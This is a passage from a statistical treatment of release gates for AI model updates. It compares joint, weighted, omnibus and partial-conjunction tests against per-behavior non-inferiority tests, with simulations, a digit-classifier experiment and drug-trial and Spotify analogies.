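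Stopping at the first failed test brings larger savings. With 1,391 prompts per behavior and 80% power per test, an unchanged candidate takes five tests on average, using about 7,000 prompts instead of the 55,640 needed for all 40 tests. With 4,008 prompts per behavior, the saving is only about 9%, because most unchanged candidates go through all 40 tests. Bad candidates still fail early if the developer first tests the behaviors that looked weak on development prompts.

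Stopping early also leaves some prompts unused. If the test ends at the fifth behavior, nobody has seen results from the other 35 prompt sets, so the team can use them in its next attempt. As long as the behaviors don't share prompts, the team has to replace only the five sets it used. The error levels of the two attempts still have to add up to 5%.

For the release decision alone, the developer can even change the order while testing. A fixed sequence supports claims about single behaviors only if the developer follows the order written down beforehand. Holm's method also supports such claims, but it needs all 40 p-values, so the developer can't stop early.

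## Joint and weighted rules

Fixed orders and tiers test each behavior separately, but a developer can also judge the 40 changes together, letting gains on some behaviors offset losses on others or allowing a few failures. By Lehmann's theorem, a monotone rule with the same 5% cap on false releases can't release any candidate that the intersection-union test would block. A joint rule that is easier to pass therefore needs a different null hypothesis, under which some candidates with a regression beyond the margin count as acceptable.

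### Weighted indices

A weighted index is one number formed by adding the changes on all behaviors with preset weights. Let dⱼ be the observed change on behavior j, sⱼ its standard error and wⱼ its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If the errors are independent,

index = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₄₀d₄₀

standard error = √(w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂² + … + w₄₀²s₄₀²)

The null hypothesis is that the true index has not risen (w₁δ₁ + … + w₄₀δ₄₀ ≤ 0). There is only one test, so it can use the full 5% level. The developer concludes that the candidate is better if the estimated change in the index is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero.

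The candidate from the earlier example gained half a point on 39 behaviors and lost 10 points on one, which here is flattery. With equal weights, its index is about +0.24 points. With 1,391 prompts per behavior, the standard error is 0.80 points for each change and 0.80/√40, or about 0.13 points, for the index. The lower confidence bound is +0.03 points, so the developer would report an improvement and release a model that is much more likely to agree with users' mistakes.

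More prompts make this worse. If these are also the true changes, the candidate passes the index test 59% of the time with 1,391 prompts per behavior and 94% of the time with 4,008. The pass rate rises because the true index has increased, and more prompts make the test precise enough to detect the increase more often.

If flattery had a weight of 5% instead of 2.5%, with the remaining weight shared equally among the other behaviors, the index would be slightly negative and the loss would be caught. But the developer would have to know beforehand that flattery was the behavior to worry about, since 40 behaviors can't all have a weight of 5%. If the developer chose the weights after the test, it could get a positive index for any candidate that had improved on at least one behavior.

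### Averages in drug trials and online experiments

O'Brien proposed tests of this kind for drug trials in *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints* (1984). He wanted good power to detect a treatment that is better on every endpoint. Logan and Tamhane explain the two weighted versions in *On O’Brien’s OLS and GLS Tests for Multiple Endpoints*. Both versions assume that the treatment has the same effect λ on every endpoint, measured in standard deviations. The null hypothesis is λ = 0 and the alternative is λ > 0, so a treatment that helps on 39 endpoints and harms on one fits neither hypothesis.

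The ordinary least squares (OLS) version adds up the changes after dividing each by its standard error:

t = (d₁/s₁ + d₂/s₂ + … + d_K/s_K) / √(sum of all entries in the correlation matrix)

With 40 independent behaviors, the denominator is √40. The candidate that lost 10 points on flattery gets t = 1.87, which is above 1.645, so it passes at the full 5% level. This is the same result as before because all the standard errors are equal. If they differed, noisier behaviors would count for less, so the weight of tone relative to flattery would depend on measurement noise. For example, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for tone, a 10-point loss would count as 7.5 standard errors on tone but 12.4 on flattery.

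The generalized least squares (GLS) version also gives less weight to a behavior that largely duplicates others, but its weights can be negative. For example, if three behaviors have equal standard deviations, the errors on the first two have a correlation of 0.2, and the errors on the third have a correlation of 0.7 with those on each of the others, the weights are 75%, 75% and −50%. A 2-point drop on the third behavior then raises the index by 1 point. Logan and Tamhane prefer the OLS version, partly for this reason. *Efficiency of multivariate tests in trials in progressive supranuclear palsy* adds that the GLS version's error rate can far exceed the intended rate in small samples.

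Averaging is attractive because it increases precision. *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases* recommends it when a disease has several aspects and few patients. In one of its examples, three endpoints have one-sided p-values of 2.5%, 4.5% and 4.5% and correlations of 0.4, and combining them gives a p-value of 1.1%. The benefit is even larger in the worked example. With 1,391 prompts per behavior, the index test has 80% power to detect an average gain of 0.32 points, while a test of improvement on one behavior needs a gain of 2 points for the same power.

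The same work compares a global test to a diversified investment portfolio. The comparison explains the test's precision well, but an investor can use the profit on one share to cover the loss on another, while a user whose mistaken belief about a medicine goes uncorrected gets little from a more courteous tone. Pan (2013), in *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies*, reports that a simple sum of effects gives the highest guaranteed power when all the effects have the same sign, which is the condition a release test has to check.

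An overall evaluation criterion is a single metric that online platforms use to judge product changes, and it may be a weighted sum of other metrics. Schultzberg and colleagues report that finding a good criterion takes long research and wide agreement within a company, that a single criterion may not suit a diverse business, and that experimenters can struggle to interpret a complicated one. They also note that the criterion usually leaves out some of the metrics that must not deteriorate, which Spotify's own decision rule tests separately.

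### Tests for any change

Omnibus tests ask whether anything has changed at all. The best known is Hotelling's T² test, whose null hypothesis is that every true change is zero (δ₁ = δ₂ = … = δ₄₀ = 0). When the errors are independent and the prompt sets are large, its statistic is

T² = (d₁/s₁)² + (d₂/s₂)² + … + (d₄₀/s₄₀)²

If nothing has changed, T² exceeds 55.8 in 5% of tests. As there is one test, the level needs no correction.

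The candidate with 39 gains of 0.5 points and a 10-point loss on flattery has a T² of about 170, of which flattery contributes 155. A 10-point gain on flattery would give the same T², because squaring removes the sign. The developer therefore can't tell from a high T² whether any behavior got worse. A low T² is also weak evidence that none did. With 1,391 prompts per behavior, a candidate with a true drop of 2 points on flattery and no other change stays below the cutoff of 55.8 about 83% of the time.

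Statisticians have adapted the test to detect only benefits. Pan describes a version by Follmann, which finds a benefit if the p-value is below twice the usual level and the sum of the effects is positive. The example candidate meets both conditions. Its p-value is low mainly because of the loss on flattery, and its 39 small gains make the sum positive, so the developer concludes that the model has improved.

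Another version, by Tang and colleagues, counts only the positive terms, so a loss of any size makes no difference. In Pan's simulations with two outcomes, it indicated a benefit 32% of the time when the treatment left the second outcome unchanged and 33% of the time when the treatment harmed it.

*A prediction‐based test for multiple endpoints* notes that O'Brien's tests outperform Hotelling's when all effects have the same direction and similar size. Neither kind of test can establish that no behavior has regressed, which is what a release decision requires. Hotelling's test is more useful for a change that should not affect any behavior, such as a move to new hardware, where a difference in either direction is worth investigating.

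### At least r of K behaviors

A developer might settle for showing that most behaviors are within their margins. Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, describe this as a compromise, because a rule based on the largest p-value loses power on long lists. Benjamini and Heller (2008) developed the method in *Screening for Partial Conjunction Hypotheses*. One of its first uses was in brain imaging, to find regions active in at least a given number of tasks.

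The null hypothesis is that fewer than r of the K behaviors are within their margins. Let p₍ᵣ₎ be the r-th smallest of the K p-values. The simplest combined p-value, which Bogomolov (2021), in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, also gives, is

p = (K − r + 1) × p₍ᵣ₎

If r = K, the multiplier is 1 and p₍ᵣ₎ is the largest p-value, which gives the intersection-union test. If r = 1, the multiplier is K and p₍ᵣ₎ is the smallest p-value, which gives the Bonferroni correction for showing that at least one behavior is within its margin. The multiplier shrinks as the claim covers more behaviors.

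If the null hypothesis is true, at least K − r + 1 behaviors are bad. We can pick exactly K − r + 1 of them, which leaves r − 1 other behaviors, so r passes must include at least one from the picked group. Each behavior in the group is tested at level 5%/(K − r + 1) and passes with at most that probability. Summing over the group, the probability that any of them passes is at most 5%, whatever the dependence between the tests.

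For 38 of 40 behaviors, the multiplier is 3, so at least 38 p-values must be at or below 1.67%. With 1,391 prompts per behavior, this raises the smallest observed change that passes from −0.7 points to −0.3. An unchanged candidate then passes each test 64% of the time. It fails 14 tests on average, so being allowed to fail two helps very little. It meets the 38-of-40 rule about once in 210,000 attempts, compared with about once in 7,500 for the intersection-union test. With 4,008 prompts per behavior, the 38-of-40 rule becomes the easier one to pass. An unchanged candidate meets it 96% of the time and passes the intersection-union test 82% of the time.

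The formula can also fail a candidate that passes the intersection-union test. If all 40 p-values are 4%, the intersection-union test shows that all 40 behaviors are within their margins, yet the formula gives a p-value of 12% for the weaker claim that at least 38 are. A method by Simes fixes this by also accepting the candidate if the 39th smallest p-value is at most 3.33% or the largest is at most 5%. Every candidate that passes the intersection-union test then passes this one too. The Simes version is valid for independent tests, such as those run on separate prompt sets, and for some kinds of positive dependence.

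Like any rule that requires only most tests to pass, neither version limits how far the other two behaviors may regress. If the other 38 behaviors really are within their margins, releasing a candidate that has lost 30 points on both flattery and unsafe compliance does not count as an error under the rule's null hypothesis.

Wang and Owen show that the size of an effect matters little here. In two of their hypothetical cases, a claim needs four successes out of five. In the first, three p-values are almost zero, the fourth is 0.049 and the fifth is 0.8. In the second, the four smallest p-values are all 0.048. The formula above gives combined p-values of 9.8% and 9.6%. The second case is very slightly stronger, despite the three overwhelming results in the first, because the test counts only how many hypotheses have support.

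Heller (2012), in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*, explains that a developer can also work through r = 1, 2, 3 and so on to find a lower confidence bound on the number of sound behaviors. For a blocked candidate, the bound might be 34 of 40. With the simple formula, though, each step uses the same threshold as Holm's method, which also identifies the sound behaviors.

### No worse on any behavior, better on at least one

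A candidate can pass the intersection-union test without improving on any behavior. Clinical statisticians often want a new treatment to be no worse than the old one on every endpoint and better on at least one. Bloch, Lai and Tubert-Bitter proposed a test for this in 2001, using Hotelling's statistic to detect improvement. Perlman and Wu (2004), in *A Note on One-Sided Tests with Multiple Endpoints*, replaced that statistic with a one-sided likelihood ratio test, which accounts for the direction of the effects.

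The null hypothesis has two parts joined by "or":

H₀: δⱼ ≤ 0 for every j, or δⱼ ≤ −mⱼ for at least one j

*A superiority-equivalence approach to one-sided tests on multiple endpoints in clinical trials* (Tamhane and Logan, 2004) uses a separate test for each comparison, which is easier to follow. The candidate has to pass all 40 non-inferiority tests at 5% and at least one of 40 superiority tests, which are tests for a true gain. Because one success is enough, the superiority tests need a correction. The simplest is Bonferroni, which sets the level of each test at 0.125%. Combining the two requirements needs no further correction, because the candidate has to meet both.

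With 4,008 prompts per behavior, an update has to show an observed gain of at least 1.4 points on some behavior. If the developer names the intended improvement before the test, only one superiority test is needed. That test can use the full 5%, so an observed gain of 0.8 points is enough. Most updates have a stated purpose, so developers can easily avoid the correction this way.

The corrected level for the superiority tests can be higher than 0.125%, because a candidate without real gains also has to pass the non-inferiority tests. With 4,008 prompts and independent tests, the level can rise to about 0.157%. With 1,391 prompts, the same reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion that the developer could drop the superiority tests entirely, because an unchanged candidate passes all 40 non-inferiority tests only once in 7,500 attempts, far below 5%. The evidence needed for an improvement in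 code would then depend on the margin for tone, so it seems better to keep the simple correction.

This rule is lenient compared with those used in some drug trials. Guo, in *Analysis of Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, presents it as an alternative to requiring superiority on every endpoint. For a model developer, it is stricter than the ordinary gate and has the same problem with low power. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Direct Approach to Simultaneous Tests of Superiority and Noninferiority*, cite simulations in which most existing versions of the rule were very conservative.

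The joint rule can pass a candidate with many small losses. Suppose 39 behaviors drop by 1 point and one gains 3. With 16,033 prompts per behavior, this candidate passes about 82% of the time, although the average across behaviors has fallen by 0.9 points. An equally weighted index would block it almost every time.

### An index with floors

An index misses a large loss on one behavior, and separate non-inferiority tests miss an accumulation of small losses. A developer can combine the two by requiring a gain on the index and setting a floor under every behavior. The floors are ordinary non-inferiority tests with wider margins Mⱼ:

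H₀: w₁δ₁ + … + w₄₀δ₄₀ ≤ 0, or δⱼ ≤ −Mⱼ for at least one j

This is an intersection-union test with 41 parts, so each part uses the full 5% level. Zhang and colleagues use the same structure to look for the candidate with the highest weighted gain among those that stay above every floor. They point out that metrics of different kinds need an explicit conversion before they can be added.

Drug developers have used an index in a similar supporting role. *Including Quantitative Benefit‐Risk Assessment in Seamless Phase 2/3 Designs With Dose Selection* describes a design by Jaki and Hampson that uses a weighted sum of interim results to pick the most promising dose. That dose must then succeed on every endpoint in the final analysis. Jaki and Hampson set the thresholds by assuming that the drug has no effect on one endpoint and an infinitely large benefit on the others, which is the same worst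 case as in Berger's second theorem. A model team could likewise use an index to pick one checkpoint for the release test.

Wider margins require far fewer prompts, because the number needed depends on the square of the distance between the true change and the floor. The next table shows how many prompts per behavior give the 40 floor tests 80% joint power when all behaviors share the same true change.

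| True change on every behavior | 2-point margin | 4-point margin | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 point | 1,781 | 641 | 2.8 times |
| 0 | 4,008 | 1,002 | 4 times |
| −1 point | 16,033 | 1,781 | 9 times |
| −1.5 points | 64,131 | 2,565 | 25 times |

For an unchanged candidate, doubling the margin cuts the required number of prompts to a quarter. The reduction is much larger for candidates with small losses, which have the most difficulty passing the 2-point gate. A candidate with the same loss on every behavior would still fail the index test, so the last two rows matter for updates with scattered losses and larger gains elsewhere. The index test needs few prompts, since 1,002 per behavior give it 80% power to detect a true average gain of 0.37 points.

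The drawback is that losses between 2 and 4 points become acceptable if the index rises. The table below shows the chance that each of four candidates will pass each rule, with 4,008 prompts per behavior, equal weights and independent tests. The last two candidates each have a regression larger than the original 2-point margin.

| Rule | No change | +0.5 on all 40 | +0.5 on 39, −3 on one | +0.5 on 39, −10 on one |
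|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection-union test | 82% | 99% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| Weighted index | 5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 94% |
| At least 38 of 40 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| No worse on any, better on one | 4% | 63% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| Index with 4-point floors | 5% | over 99.9% | 68% | practically 0 |

The fourth rule does poorly in the second column because it looks for a clear gain on a single behavior, while the index adds up 40 gains that are each too small to detect.

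### Which losses to allow

The best argument for allowing trade-offs is that the plain gate already makes them implicitly, and in a rather odd way. A loss of up to 2 points on any behavior has no effect on the decision, but another tenth of a point blocks the release. The gate rejects a candidate that loses 2.5 points on tone and improves by 8 on invented facts, though most users would probably prefer it. Improving some behaviors also tends to worsen others, as with false refusals and unsafe compliance, and a gate with tight margins on both leaves little room to change either.

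Zhang and colleagues constructed an example of how much a floor can reduce an update's average gain. The full update raises the average over eight behaviors by 11.5 points but lowers one of them by 6. With a floor of 1 point, meaning no behavior may drop by more than that, the team can blend in only a sixth of the update, and the average gain shrinks to 1.9 points. Allowing a 2-point drop would let the team blend in a third of the update, for an average gain of 3.8 points.

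But the example also supports keeping the floor. If the team can blend two groups of the model's parameters in different proportions, it finds a candidate that gains 6.7 points on average and still meets the 1-point floor. The team would have had less reason to look for this candidate if it could have released the original update based on its average. Zhang and colleagues built the example to make this possible, and they don't claim that real models separate so neatly.

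One objection to trade-offs is that they depend on weights, which determine how much of a gain on one behavior offsets a loss on another. With equal weights, a 1-point gain in tone offsets a 1-point worse score on unsafe compliance. But a percentage point matters more for some behaviors than others. If a model's refusal rate for harmful requests falls from 99% to 97%, it answers three times as many of them, while a fall in courteous replies from 60% to 58% is barely noticeable. Another objection is that the people who lose may not be the ones who gain. A customer whose product depends on one behavior gets no benefit from a higher average over the other 39.

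A larger weight doesn't solve this, because only a floor limits the loss on a given behavior. Even if unsafe compliance has half the total weight, the index still rises when a 3-point loss there comes with 4-point gains on everything else.

A mixed rule therefore seems more sensible than a pure index. The developer could add an index to the suggested tiers, keeping the 2-point margin for 8 behaviors where a loss can hurt someone who gets nothing in return and setting 4-point floors for the other 32. The floor tests would then need 64,128 prompts in total, and the index test would have 80% power to detect an average gain of about 0.34 points. If the people responsible can't agree on weights before the test, the developer can drop the index and keep the floors, but would then have no protection against many small losses.

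## What simulations show

Researchers use simulations to measure how often a gate lets a regression through. They choose a candidate's true changes, draw artificial test results thousands of times and count how often each gate releases the candidate. Real releases can't provide this measurement because the developer never learns the true changes.

### Five gates on the same artificial data

Zhang and colleagues simulated models with 1, 8 or 32 behaviors and 128, 512 or 2,048 test examples for each behavior, running 20,000 trials per setting. On each example, the candidate scored either 20 points more or 20 points less than the incumbent, and the probability of each result determined the true change. With 512 examples, the standard error was about 0.88 points, close to the 0.80 points in the worked example. The margin was 2 points and the significance level was 5%.

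The harmful candidate has a true drop of 2.2 points on one behavior, just beyond the margin, and gains 8 points on all the others. The other behaviors pass almost every time, so the decision depends on the test for the behavior that dropped. By Berger's second theorem, this is close to the worst case for the intersection-union test. The table shows how often each gate released this candidate with 512 examples per behavior.

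| Gate | 1 behavior | 8 behaviors | 32 behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm tests with Bonferroni correction | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Point estimates | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Intersection-union test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Intersection-union test with Bonferroni correction | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Intersection-union test using Hoeffding's inequality | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The harm-test gate gets worse as behaviors are added because of its multiplicity correction. With 32 harm tests at 5% each, a sound candidate would often set off a false alarm, so each test runs at about 0.16% instead. At that level, a test almost never detects a drop of 2.2 points. In the worked example with 1,391 prompts, the same correction for 40 behaviors would move the limit of each harm test from −3.3 points to −4.4.

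Much larger drops can also pass a harm test if the data are noisy enough. Zhang and colleagues calculate pass rates for a candidate with a 20-point drop, using a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 10. The candidate passes a single harm test at the 5% level 56% of the time and a non-inferiority test 0.08% of the time.

The gate based on point estimates does about as well as a coin toss, and more data would help only slowly. With 2,048 examples, it would still release the harmful candidate about a third of the time.

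The intersection-union test stays below its 5% cap for two reasons. First, it counts whole examples, so its threshold can't be set to give exactly 5%. A candidate needs at least 250 gains in 512 examples to pass, and a candidate exactly at the margin reaches that about 4.5% of the time. Second, the extra 0.2 points of true drop reduce the rate to about 2.7%.

### Checking the power against the product formula

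To measure power, Zhang and colleagues used a candidate that is truly 1 point better than the incumbent on every behavior. The table shows how often it passed the intersection-union test.

| Examples per behavior | 1 behavior | 8 behaviors | 32 behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results agree with the product formula. With 512 examples, the exact chance of passing one test is about 95.6%, so the chance of passing all the tests is 70% for 8 behaviors (0.956⁸) and 24% for 32 (0.956³²). The simulated rate for one behavior was slightly too high by chance, at 96.0%. Using that figure would give 27% for 32 behaviors, so a small error in the power of one test matters on a long list. With 2,048 examples, the candidate is almost seven standard errors above the limit on each behavior, and failures were too rare to affect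 the rounded rates.

With 512 examples, the unnecessary Bonferroni correction in the fourth row of the first table lowers the candidate's chance of passing from 69% to 16% for 8 behaviors. For 32 behaviors, the candidate never passed the corrected gate in 20,000 trials.

### Shared examples and repeated searches

Another run with 32 behaviors and 512 examples varied how many of the examples were used to test every behavior. The better candidate's joint power was 24% when no examples were shared, 63% when half were, and 96% when all were. The harmful candidate passed between 2.8% and 2.9% of the time in all three cases, which is consistent with the proof for dependent tests.

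The 96% is an upper limit that real behaviors are unlikely to reach. In the simulation, all 32 behaviors have the same true change, and with full sharing they also have the same random error, so the 32 tests are copies of one test. In practice, if a developer scores the same customer answers for tone and for invented facts, many answers will pass on one and fail on the other. Even the 63% depends on a correlation of 0.5 between the test results, which is high.

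Zhang and colleagues also simulated a team that tests many harmful candidates and releases any that passes. Each candidate had a true drop of 2.05 points on a single score, measured on 2,048 examples. With 100 candidates and no correction, the team released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Splitting the 5% level equally among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The candidates' results were independent, as in the earlier calculation for checkpoints, and each candidate passed about 3.6% of the time without correction, so the expected rate is 1 − 0.964¹⁰⁰, or about 97%.

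Another simulation measured how much improvement remains after a careful search. It used the constructed update described earlier. Within the margin, blending all the parameters in one proportion can raise that update's average by at most 1.9 points, while blending two groups of parameters separately can raise it by 6.7. The team chose one blend on development data, then tested it once on fresh data using Hoeffding's inequality.

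| Examples per behavior | Average gain, one proportion | Average gain, two proportions | Blends blocked, two proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.7 points | 1.0 points | 4.8% |
| 512 | 1.0 points | 3.7 points | 3.5% |
| 2,048 | 1.3 points | 4.8 points | 2.5% |

The gate blocked few blends, so most of the lost gain came from the choice of blend. With little data, the team has to pick a blend far inside the limits to have a good chance of passing, and such a blend contains less of the update. None of the 4,000 trials in any setting released a harmful blend, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.09%.

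### The test on real digit classifiers

Zhang and colleagues also tried the procedure on very small real models, networks with one hidden layer of 48 units. The data were 1,797 images of handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits counted as a behavior, with a margin of 3 points. The incumbent correctly classified 94.8% of the images held back for reporting.

The first protocol continued training on the digits 0 to 4 only, so that the network would forget the others, and its overall accuracy fell to 73.0%. The researchers blended the incumbent with this damaged update, picked the best blend on development images and tested it on about 36 images per digit. They did this for five random splits of the data, and the gate blocked all five blends. After seeing these results, they designed a second protocol that continued training on all ten digits. This update reached 95.9% accuracy, but the gate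 again blocked all five blends, so the incumbent stayed in place in all ten attempts.

With so few test images, this outcome was certain. A blend had to beat the incumbent by about 38 points on every digit, which is impossible where the incumbent is already right more than 90% of the time. The requirement is this high because the allowance for error under Hoeffding's inequality, √(2 × ln 20 / 36), is 41 points for 36 images, and the margin offsets only 3 of those points. Reducing the allowance to the size of the margin would take about 37 times as many images as the whole data set contains.

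A better test would have helped, but 36 images per digit are too few for almost any purpose here. A blend that has lost 3% of the images and gained none would still give the same answers as the incumbent on all 36 images of a digit 0.97³⁶, or 33%, of the time. No valid test at the 5% level can therefore pass a blend, even if it agrees perfectly with the incumbent on those images. Perfect agreement would be enough only with at least 99 images per digit.

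Some of the ten blocked blends may have been good. On the reporting images, five lost no accuracy on any digit, and three had a net loss of one image on their worst digit. The other two had net losses of two and four images on theirs. One image changes a digit's accuracy by almost 3 points, so we can't tell from these results which blends were within the margin. The second protocol reused the images from the first, so its five failures are not independent evidence.

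Zhang and colleagues did not test a language model. Their experiment shows that the procedure runs from training to decision and keeps the incumbent when the data are insufficient, but no useful update passed in the experiment.

### Spotify's decision rules

Schultzberg and colleagues simulated a gate for product changes that also requires an improvement. Their Decision Rule 1 releases a change only if it meets two conditions:

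- At least one success metric, which the change is meant to improve, shows a significant gain.
- Every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test.

Decision Rule 2 adds two more:

- No metric shows a significant deterioration. This covers the success and guardrail metrics and some additional ones, such as the share of users whose app crashes.
- No quality test finds a fault in the experiment itself, such as a split of users between the two versions that differs from the plan.

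Schultzberg and colleagues describe the second rule as the default in Spotify's testing platform. Its extra conditions can only block a change, so they don't raise the false release rate. But they can also block a good change, so the power correction has to account for them.

Let S be the number of success metrics, G the number of guardrails, D the number of additional deterioration metrics and Q the number of quality tests. The harm and quality tests share a total level α₋, which each of the S + G + D + Q tests divides equally with the rest. In the worst case, these tests wrongly block a share α₋ of the good changes that meet the other conditions. If the other conditions wrongly block a share β′, a good change gets through with probability (1 − α₋)(1 − β′). Setting this equal to 1 − β gives β′ = (β − α₋)/(1 − α₋). The guardrails and the success condition then split β′ equally, so each test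 may fail a good change with probability

β* = (β − α₋) / ((1 − α₋)(G + 1))

The simulation had five success metrics, five guardrails, two additional deterioration metrics and two quality tests. With β at 20% and α₋ at 5%, β* is 2.6%, so each success and guardrail test needs 97.4% power instead of 80%. A guardrail then needs about 2.1 times as many users, by the earlier sample size formula. The table shows results for a good change, with 100,000 repetitions per setting.

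| Success and guardrail metrics | Corrections | All five guardrails pass | Rule 2 releases the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | 32.8% | 25.5% |
| Independent | Level and power | 87.4% | 85.9% |
| Correlation of 0.99 | None | 76.6% | 61.8% |
| Correlation of 0.99 | Level and power | 96.6% | 95.2% |

Correcting only the significance levels left the guardrail pass rates at 32.8% and 76.6%. The product formula again fits the independent case, since 0.8⁵ is 32.8% and 0.974⁵ is about 87.5%. Schultzberg and colleagues say they used a slightly more lenient correction from their appendix, but that correction would give about 85%, so the simulated rate seems to come from the formula above.

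At a correlation of 0.99, the five guardrails behave almost like one test, and the corrected design has far more power than the 80% target. The extra power requires more data. Replacing the number of tests with Nyholt's effective number lowers the release rate to 86.9% at this correlation and leaves the independent case unchanged.

The simulation also shows that low joint power can hide the problem of false gains on the success metrics. Suppose a change has no effect on anything. If five independent success metrics are each tested at 5% without correction, at least one shows a gain by chance about 23% of the time. If all the metrics are independent, Rule 2 releases the change only 4.7% of the time, because the guardrails rarely all pass. When the guardrails have a correlation of 0.99, they usually pass together, and the rate rises to 11.3%. The full set of corrections lowers it to 4.5%. A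 team that adds data so that its guardrails pass more often should therefore check its success metrics too.

In this simulation, the guardrails are either all unchanged or all exactly at their margins. No scenario has one guardrail beyond its margin and the rest in good condition. When all the guardrails are at their margins, independent ones almost never pass together, so the simulated false release rate is close to zero. This is the easy case for the intersection-union test, and the harmful candidate that Zhang and colleagues constructed is a much better check of the 5% cap.

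Adding a harm test to each guardrail reduces power only slightly. In a separate simulation with a million repetitions, Schultzberg and colleagues ran the harm test 100 times as the data came in. A guardrail designed for 80% power passed both tests 79.3% of the time, and one designed for 95% power passed both 93.0% of the time.

The effect in the worked example depends on the number of prompts. Suppose 40 harm tests against zero share a 5% level, and the developer looks at the data once. With 4,008 prompts per behavior, a harm test raises an alarm when the observed change is below −1.4 points, but the non-inferiority test already requires −1.2 or better, so the harm tests never change the decision. With 16,033 prompts, they would block updates that pass the non-inferiority test with observed drops between 0.7 and 1.6 points. A developer who deliberately chose a 2-point margin shouldn't let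 a harm test overrule it.

### A global test compared with co-primary endpoints

*Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases* compares the intersection-union test, called co-primary analysis in drug trials, with a global test that averages the results on two outcomes. In the simulated trial, each of 32 patients takes the drug and a placebo at different times. Each scenario uses 10,000 data sets and a one-sided significance level of 5%. The next table gives the power when the outcomes' correlation is 0.4, with effects measured in standard deviations.

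| Effects on outcomes 1 and 2 | Global test | Co-primary analysis | Product of the two separate powers | Outcome 1 alone | Outcome 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 91% | 66% | 62% | 86% | 72% |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 85% | 47% | 44% | 87% | 51% |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 85% | 56% | 52% | 72% | 72% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 75% | 41% | 36% | 72% | 50% |

Co-primary analysis always has less power than a test of the weaker outcome alone. Correlation between the outcomes raises its power only three to five points above the product of their separate powers. The global test is usually more powerful than a test of the stronger outcome alone, but not in the second row.

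Co-primary analysis tests whether the drug works on both outcomes, while the global test tests whether its average effect is positive. These numbers therefore don't show that the global test is a better way to reach the same conclusion. The difference is clearest when the drug has an effect of 0.5 on one outcome and none on the other, and the outcomes have a correlation of 0.9. In that scenario, the global test succeeded in 41% of data sets and co-primary analysis in 5%. The 41% is the global test's power to detect a positive average effect, but it would be a false positive rate if the result were used to claim that the drug works on both outcomes.

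The study mainly argues that co-primary analysis has far too low an error rate, only 0.7% when the drug works on neither outcome and their correlation is 0.4. It suggests using a higher significance level for each endpoint, but this fails for the same reason as the proposal by Niehaus and colleagues. In the study's example, two endpoints with a correlation of 0.3 would each use a two-sided level of 21.9%, and a drug with a strong effect on only one of them would succeed about 11% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%.

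The scenarios don't include a drug that makes an outcome worse, which is the case a release gate has to guard against. The formula for the global test reproduces the 41%, so it can also be used to calculate a result for that case. If the drug improved one outcome by 0.5 standard deviations and worsened the other by 0.2, with the same correlation of 0.9, the global test would still succeed about 21% of the time.

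### Artificial candidates and real updates

The proof of the 5% cap already covers any number of behaviors and any dependence between their tests, so simulation adds little to it. Simulation is more useful for finding mistakes in the program that runs the gate. For example, if a programmer adds the allowance for error where the formula subtracts it, a non-inferiority test becomes a harm test. Reports on ordinary candidates might not reveal this for months, but a few hundred simulated runs with an artificial candidate just beyond the margin would. Simulation also provides estimates for cases that are hard to calculate, such as tests that share half their examples or harm tests with 100 interim looks.

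A developer could make such a check more realistic by taking the paired results of two existing models and changing enough scores to create a drop of known size on one behavior. Resampling whole prompts would preserve the real correlations between behaviors measured on the same prompts, whereas the three studies had to assume those correlations.

Zhang and colleagues drew independent examples, so their results don't show what happens when a prompt set contains six rewordings of each question. They also chose the true changes, and that choice strongly affects the results. A candidate that gains 1 point on each of 32 behaviors passes 24% of the time with 512 examples per behavior. An unchanged candidate would pass one test about 72% of the time and all 32 about once in 40,000 attempts. The 1-point gain therefore makes passing all 32 tests roughly 10,000 times as likely, and only records of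 real updates can show which candidate is more typical.

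## How often an update makes some behavior worse

The claim that some regression is nearly certain on a long list of behaviors may refer to false alarms in the tests or to real drops in the model. With 40 behaviors, the probability of at least one can be 87% in either case, but false alarms and real drops need different remedies.

### False alarms and true regressions

Suppose an update leaves every true rate unchanged, and the developer runs 40 independent harm tests, each checking for any drop at the 5% level. The probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, and the average number of false alarms is two.

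Now suppose the developer can measure every rate perfectly, but each behavior independently has a 5% chance of a true drop beyond its margin. The arithmetic is the same, so there is an 87% chance that at least one behavior drops that far, and this time the gate should block the candidate.

A Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms. If each harm test runs at 0.125%, the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5%. Using more prompts doesn't reduce false alarms by itself, because the threshold of a 5% test shrinks with the noise and an unchanged candidate still crosses it 5% of the time. But extra prompts can restore the power lost to the correction. The developer can also use fresh prompts to retest the behaviors that raised alarms. A false alarm then has to happen twice, and the chance of that on at least one of the 40 behaviors is about 10%.

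Testing on more prompts makes a true regression easier to detect, and a correction for multiple testing changes how much evidence an alarm requires, but neither removes the regression. If 87% of candidates are worse beyond the margin on some behavior, a good gate will block most candidates. A gate with low power also blocks good candidates, and more prompts do fix that problem. To get more of the regressed candidates through the gate, the developer has to train better ones or accept wider margins.

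Correlation lowers both probabilities. The next table uses the earlier model in which every pair of behaviors has the same correlation. Each behavior still has a 5% chance of a false alarm or a true regression.

| Correlation | Chance of at least one among 40 | Average number when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 67% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 4.6 |
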